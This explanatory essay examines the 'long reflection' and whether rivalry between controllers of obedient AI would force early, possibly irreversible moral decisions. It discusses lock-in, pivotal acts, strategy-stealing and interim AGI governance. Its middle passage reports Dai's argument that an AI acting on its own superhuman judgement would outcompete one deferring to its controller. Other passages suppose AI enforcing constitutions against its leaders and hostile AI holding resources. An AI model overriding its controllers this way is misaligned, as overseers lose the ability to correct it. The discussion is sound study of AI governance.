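The long reflection would give people time to resolve moral disagreements like these. If frightened rivals fight before it ends, the winner's moral views could count for far more than anyone else's.

### What Ord and MacAskill propose

The philosopher Toby Ord described the long reflection in *The Precipice*, a 2020 book about threats to humanity's future. *What is existential security*, a forum post that quotes the book at length, sets out his strategy. Humanity first reaches existential security, a lasting state in which the risk of permanent catastrophe is low. It then holds the long reflection, and only afterwards works to achieve its potential. Security comes first because even a small yearly risk makes catastrophe almost certain over a long enough time.

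*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reprints interviews in which another philosopher, William MacAskill, explained the idea. He imagined perhaps ten billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is valuable before anyone settled the stars or committed civilisation to one path. If humanity may last billions of years, that is like a person thinking for a few minutes before choosing a career. MacAskill favours such caution because clever and serious people have made terrible moral mistakes. Aristotle, for example, defended slavery, and MacAskill thinks people today are probably making errors as bad.

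Ord suggested that the long reflection might last centuries or more, and the forum encyclopedia entry *Long reflection* lists figures of up to millions of years. MacAskill has since made the idea more flexible. His essay *Viatopia* (2026), written for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, treats the long reflection as one way to reach a broader goal: a society on track for a nearly best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. Such a society would keep many options open, encourage people to examine their values and let better arguments win over time. It would also be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn these arrangements.

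### Hanson and other critics

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021) that many small choices add up within a few decades to changes that would be extremely hard to undo. Preventing such changes for centuries would take far more coordination than preventing nuclear war, and would amount to a world government. People who grew up in this static world might come to think it ideal, and it might never end if any small group could veto ending it.

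In the discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, one reader replied that the reflection could allow changes that are hard to reverse and forbid only irreversible ones. Hanson answered that, with enough effort, people could reverse almost anything short of total extinction, so it isn't clear what such a rule would forbid. Another reader doubted that people would wait a thousand years for a cure for ageing while philosophers debated whether they should want one. A third pointed out that AGI will probably arrive long before a reflection lasting many centuries could reach any conclusions.

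These objections are strong against freezing society but weaker against postponing a few very large steps, such as launching an independent superintelligence or settling other star systems. Someone would still have to enforce the delay, and those most eager to take these steps might be governments with armies.

Lukas Gloor, in an essay that MichaelA also quotes, objects to relying on future moral reflection at all. He argues that if wise and modest altruists end up controlling the future, people will already have avoided most of the worst outcomes. He sees a greater danger that events will pass a point of no return before such people gain control. He considers this a reason to work on preventing the worst futures now instead of leaving the matter to descendants who may never get to decide.

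### The objection from rivalry

Rivalry between controllers gives the critics a more specific argument:

1. Working out what is valuable takes a long time.
2. Rivals with obedient AI cannot stay at peace for that long.
3. Therefore, someone will decide by force which values prevail before the reflection is over.

The conclusion also assumes that the winner of a war won't let moral reflection continue. Without that assumption, the argument shows only that a war would interrupt the reflection.

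Whether peace lasts depends on how the risk of war changes over time. If the chance of a decisive attack stays at 1% a year, peace has a 90% chance of lasting ten years, a 37% chance of lasting a century and practically no chance of lasting 10,000 years. If the yearly risk starts at 1% but halves every decade, peace has about an 82% chance of lasting forever. Ord's existential security requires something like this falling risk. Better inspections and defences would lower the risk, while algorithms that need fewer and fewer chips would raise it.

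Reflection may also take much less time than Ord and MacAskill first suggested. *For A Deep Reflection*, by a colleague of MacAskill's at Forethought, says Ord never meant the long reflection as an exact proposal. It argues that AI could eventually make more moral progress in a few years than humans could in 1,000. It bases this on *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), in which MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could do enormous amounts of intellectual work very quickly.

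But AI would speed up weapons research as well as moral reflection. If both go 100 times faster, a thousand years' worth of reflection takes ten years, and the rivals also develop a thousand years' worth of new weapons in that decade. They have to survive as many dangerous inventions as they would at the original speed. Faster reflection does help with risks that depend on how many years pass, such as a change of leader. To help with the risks from new weapons, reflection would have to speed up more than weapons research.

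Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI safety for many years, fears the opposite. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview with Dai, discusses whether AI's philosophical and strategic judgement will lag dangerously behind its ability in coding, mathematics and science. Dai argues that it could because AI training needs either huge amounts of data or fast, easily obtained feedback, and philosophy offers neither. A computer can check a proof or run a program, but nobody has a test for whether future generations count equally. A reader of *For A Deep Reflection* adds that long chains of reasoning tend to go wrong when people can't check them against experience.

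Competition makes this worse. A government will probably find out that its AI hackers are poor when a rival breaks into its networks, but it may never find out that its moral theory is poor. Dai argues in *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* that if decision-makers don't understand a problem, people are unlikely to solve it before they deploy AI. Solving the problems that leaders do understand can even bring deployment forward, because those are the problems holding them back. Making AI obedient could have this effect, since it would remove the most obvious reason to wait while leaving the moral questions open.

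### Three senses of being forced

A rivalry can force a moral decision in three senses: it can make a controller act on a moral view that others reasonably reject, let victory determine whose values count, and make the result irreversible.

Winning a war over a moral question doesn't always make the result permanent. In the American Civil War, Abraham Lincoln had to act on contested views about slavery and the Union, and victory settled which view became law. But within about forty years, the Southern states had taken the vote away from most of their Black citizens. The example also shows that a reversible result isn't always better. Reversibility does leave room to correct mistakes, which matters most to people who think their own generation is probably making some.

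The table compares four ways a contest between controllers might turn out.

| Outcome | Must someone act on a contested view? | Does victory select whose values count? | Is the result irreversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pivotal act buys time | Yes | Partly, because the winner sets the rules | Only if the winner stays in power |
| The victor keeps power | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| A balance of power lasts | Yes, but nobody decides for everyone | No, though starting strength matters | Possibly, if the balance freezes |
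| Obedient AI builds a value-aligned successor | Yes | Yes, unless others help choose the values | Yes, unless people can still correct the successor |

### Time bought by a pivotal act

Yudkowsky's plan, like Ord's, puts safety first and leaves the deep moral questions for later. The first powerful AGI would do one limited job, stopping all other projects. People would then take the time to properly build an AI that acts on humanity's considered values. Unlike most supporters of the long reflection, Yudkowsky expects safety to come from a single drastic act.

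If the plan worked, it would defeat the objection, because one use of force would protect the reflection that followed. The controller would still have to decide beforehand how many deaths the act was worth. It would also need rules for the pause, and these would favour some values over others. For instance, a ban on research into copying human minds would favour people who think such copies would be a disaster over people who hope to be copied.

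Ending the pause could be harder than starting it. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), also by MacAskill, describes how rulers could achieve "lock-in escape velocity". A world government that is secure for ten years uses them to secure another twenty, then uses those twenty to secure forty more. A controller who wanted twenty years of safety for reflection would have an honest reason to take the first step. Moral philosophy also has no obvious end point, so the controller would always have a respectable reason to extend the pause.

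### A victor who keeps power

People often define lock-in as a situation that nobody can escape. MacAskill finds this too narrow, because it leaves out rulers who could change course but never will. He prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which global value lock-in happens when the range of values that powerful actors might adopt becomes much smaller and is very unlikely to widen again. *Here Are The Pathways*, by the founder of an organisation that studies lock-in, uses a looser definition, in which some feature of the world (usually a bad one) stays stable for centuries or longer.

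*Persistent Path-Dependence* explains how a victor could use AGI to preserve a constitution indefinitely. The victor trains an AGI to understand the constitution and makes enforcing it the AGI's goal. Every military and police robot has to obey the constitution and stop anyone from building robots that don't. The victor stores copies of the AGI in many places so that no accident or attack can destroy them all. As the working copies learn and change, officials reload the original to check that the copies still have the same goals.

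Other technologies could remove the usual causes of political change. A ruler who didn't age would never need a successor. Rulers could also design new citizens, most of them probably AIs, to sincerely approve of the government, which would leave little need for secret police. Even without a dictator, a society that designed its children to share its morals might no longer have newcomers who question those morals.

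A victor could still hold the long reflection, or give up power. MacAskill considers this less likely under a dictator, because moral progress often depends on having to answer opponents in open debate. Someone who wins a struggle for world power is also more likely than average to be cruel or narcissistic. A well-meaning victor would be better, but could still preserve serious mistakes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of developers training powerful AI in the 1960s, when many people accepted moral views that are now widely abhorred.

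The objection fits best when a victor locks in its own values, because all three senses of being forced then apply. That outcome is far from certain, however. MacAskill's personal estimate is that the variance in how good the long-run future might be will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover, so even a leading writer on lock-in expects much to stay open. *Beyond existential risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) argues that such changes deserve attention alongside the danger of extinction. A controller who attacked to save humanity would therefore also have to consider what its victory might lock in.

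### Reflection under a balance of power

If no controller wins, each could let its AI guard its interests while people continued their moral reflection. Christiano's 2019 "strategy-stealing assumption" gives a reason to hope this would work. The name comes from games in which an extra move never hurts. The second player can't have a guaranteed winning strategy in such a game, because the first player could make any move and then follow that strategy.

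Christiano applied this to AI. Suppose a hostile AI has 1% of the world's resources and people have the other 99%. If people form 99 groups, each with as much as the AI, and each group can copy the AI's methods, each should end up with as much influence as the AI. Together they would keep 99% of the influence over the future. The strategy-stealing assumption is that people can copy the AI whatever it does. The influence they gain is flexible, so they can use it later for whatever they decide is good. A controller could tell an obedient AI to gather resources and keep its owner in charge, and decide ethical questions later.

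Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail. The most obvious is that alignment might be too hard, leaving people without an AI that could copy a hostile AI's strategy. Building obedient AI would remove that problem. Another is that people need food and clean air and a hostile AI doesn't, but this matters less between human controllers, who all need them. However, some controllers may not care about the distant future or may hand their resources to an AI that only seems trustworthy, and copying an opponent's strategy is not enough in a contest that everyone can lose.

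For example, suppose a ruthless controller threatens an attack with a 60% chance of victory and a 40% chance of destroying both sides. A cautious rival values its own victory at 3, the other side's victory at 2 and destruction at 0. Defying the threat is worth 1.2 to the rival and surrendering is worth 2, so it surrenders. The ruthless controller values everything except its own victory at 0, so it would never give in to the same threat. The cautious rival can't copy this strategy, because it depends on not minding destruction.

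A first strike creates a further difficulty, because a victim can't copy an attack that has already destroyed it and would have to strike first instead. If two equal controllers both tried this, each would have a 50% chance of winning everything. Their expected influence would be equal, as the assumption predicts, but one of them would soon have none. The assumption is about expected influence, which can stay the same even if peace and joint reflection end.

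Obedience could also put a controller at a disadvantage. In a discussion with Christiano, Dai argued that an AI that defers to its controller's mistakes will do worse than one that acts on its own superhuman judgement. Christiano replied that controllers mainly want to stay in charge and gain flexible influence, and that a good AI would understand this. Such an AI may keep its controller competitive, but a controller who keeps up by following the AI's advice on ever larger matters leaves less and less to human reflection.

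Even in a peaceful contest, a controller who pauses to reflect may end up worse off. Suppose two controllers each own half of the world's resources, which total 1, and compete for new territory also worth 1. Each wins a share in proportion to what it spends. In the stable outcome, both spend half of what they have and finish with 0.75, though each would have 1 if they agreed to split the territory. A controller who stayed out to reflect would finish with 0.5, and the other would have 1.25.

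The new territory might be in space. *Persistent Path-Dependence* estimates that a few minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output could send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy and to other galaxies. If so, the race might waste little, but an early start would matter a great deal if finders were keepers. In a November 2026 podcast in Forethought's *ForeWord*, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discussed whether the United States could lock its rivals out of space. They considered how SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket was flying, and whether dominance in space could break nuclear deterrence. Parrack expects the United States to build that capability but refrain from using it.

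If defence became much easier than attack, the balance could last. Each controller could then change its mind about ethics for as long as it liked, but a country that started with 5% of the world's resources might keep about 5% forever, however good its ideas were. Trade and persuasion could change that somewhat, but starting strength would still largely determine each country's share, as victory does in a war.

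Writers disagree about whether AI power should be spread widely. In *How to make the future better*, MacAskill calls preventing autocracy a key way to keep options open. In the discussion of *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, Dai responded to a proposal to spread AI power by saying it would worsen almost all the problems on Dai's list and that it was unclear which ones it would improve. Both concerns are reasonable, because a single ruler needn't listen to anyone and hundreds of competing controllers would find it very hard to agree to slow down. A few large powers that argue with one another and can still make agreements seem better placed to reflect than either, provided they don't attack each other first.

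### Obedient AI as a stepping stone

Herd proposed in 2024 that an obedient superintelligence should help design its own replacement. In Herd's view, obedience is a good first step because a controller can still correct the AI's mistakes, but someone malevolent will eventually get hold of such an AI. Before that happens, people should have the obedient AI solve value alignment and then hand power to an AI with good values.

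Herd hopes there will be time for a long reflection, but the plan doesn't depend on one. Herd thinks an AI with values anywhere near common human preferences could make a world that nearly everyone would consider thousands of times better than any so far. MacAskill was much more cautious in 2018, and thought it reckless to tell even obedient "lapdog AIs" running the economy to work out what is right and then do it. MacAskill thought AI should offer arguments and leave the judgements to people, or take over the decisions gradually, perhaps over a very long time.

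The more threatening the rivals are, the sooner it makes sense to hand over control to a successor, and the less time that leaves for moral reflection. Suppose a successor built today would have a 50% chance of a disastrous flaw, and research halves this chance every five years. If each year of human control brings a 1% chance that someone malevolent seizes the AI, the best time to hand over is after about 14 years. The chance of a flaw is then just under 7%, and the chance of a good outcome is about 81%. If the yearly chance of seizure is 5%, the best time is after less than five years, when the chance of a flaw is still 27%.

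Herd's plan therefore avoids permanent human rule by having the controller make one very large moral decision fairly early. The controller would choose the values, or at least the method for finding them, and might never be able to reverse the choice. The plan also depends on the worldwide moratorium on further AGI that Herd hopes for. A successor that kept listening to people and let them correct it would leave more room for reflection, but a malevolent person might also try to correct it.

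### How a victor's choices could stay reversible

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would follow if the first AGI project became so powerful that it was in effect a world government. It tentatively suggests that it would be better for several democratic governments to run the project than for one government or company, because the others could resist if one member became authoritarian. It also suggests that these governments call their arrangement temporary and agree to renegotiate it after a fixed number of years, because people would design a better permanent government once they had thought longer and had AGI to help.

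Intelsat, an international satellite organisation, is a precedent for replacing interim terms with permanent ones. Its members started under interim agreements in 1964 and replaced them in 1973. But no member could have used a communications satellite to force the others to keep the old terms. The leaders of an AGI project might be able to use AGI to do that, so a written end date would not be enough to ensure that the interim terms were replaced.

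AI that could preserve a constitution might also be able to ensure that it expires on an agreed date. Each member's military and police AI would stop supporting the interim government on that date, and the other members would have to verify this in advance. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects that AI may make very strong commitments of this kind possible. An AI that upheld the date against its own leaders would no longer be fully obedient, and somebody would have to decide what it should do in a real emergency. Unbreakable commitments could also be dangerous, since a state could commit itself to retaliating after an attack even when this would hurt the state itself.

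Voting rules matter for similar reasons. Forethought recommends giving each member a fixed share of the votes. If votes were proportional to population, a country could take over by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. If every country had one vote, people in about 100 smaller countries would each have at least 100 times the voting power of an American. But fixed shares could become very unfair as populations changed, which is another reason to renegotiate them.

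A good exit rule could reduce the risk that worries Hanson, that a pause would never end. If 20 groups must all agree to end the pause, and each has an independent 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that it ends is only 12%. If the pause instead expires on a fixed date unless all 20 vote to extend it, the chance that it continues is 12%, even if each group is 90% likely to want more time. This rule could end the reflection too early, but people could start another pause more easily than they could escape a permanent one.

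The project's choices would also affect countries outside it. Forethought warns that these countries might steal the AI or attack the project if they expected it to rule them, and recommends offering them major benefits and credible guarantees of their sovereignty. A coalition of democracies would leave out China, the country most able to attack. Including China would make an attack less likely and keep a wider range of moral views in the project, but Forethought is reluctant to give authoritarian governments much formal power over it.

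The length of the interim period may matter as much as who takes part. If the coalition's leaders could build a loyal robot police force in five years, a ten-year term would expire too late. A shorter term would reduce this risk, but each renewal would give members another chance to fight over who should be in charge.
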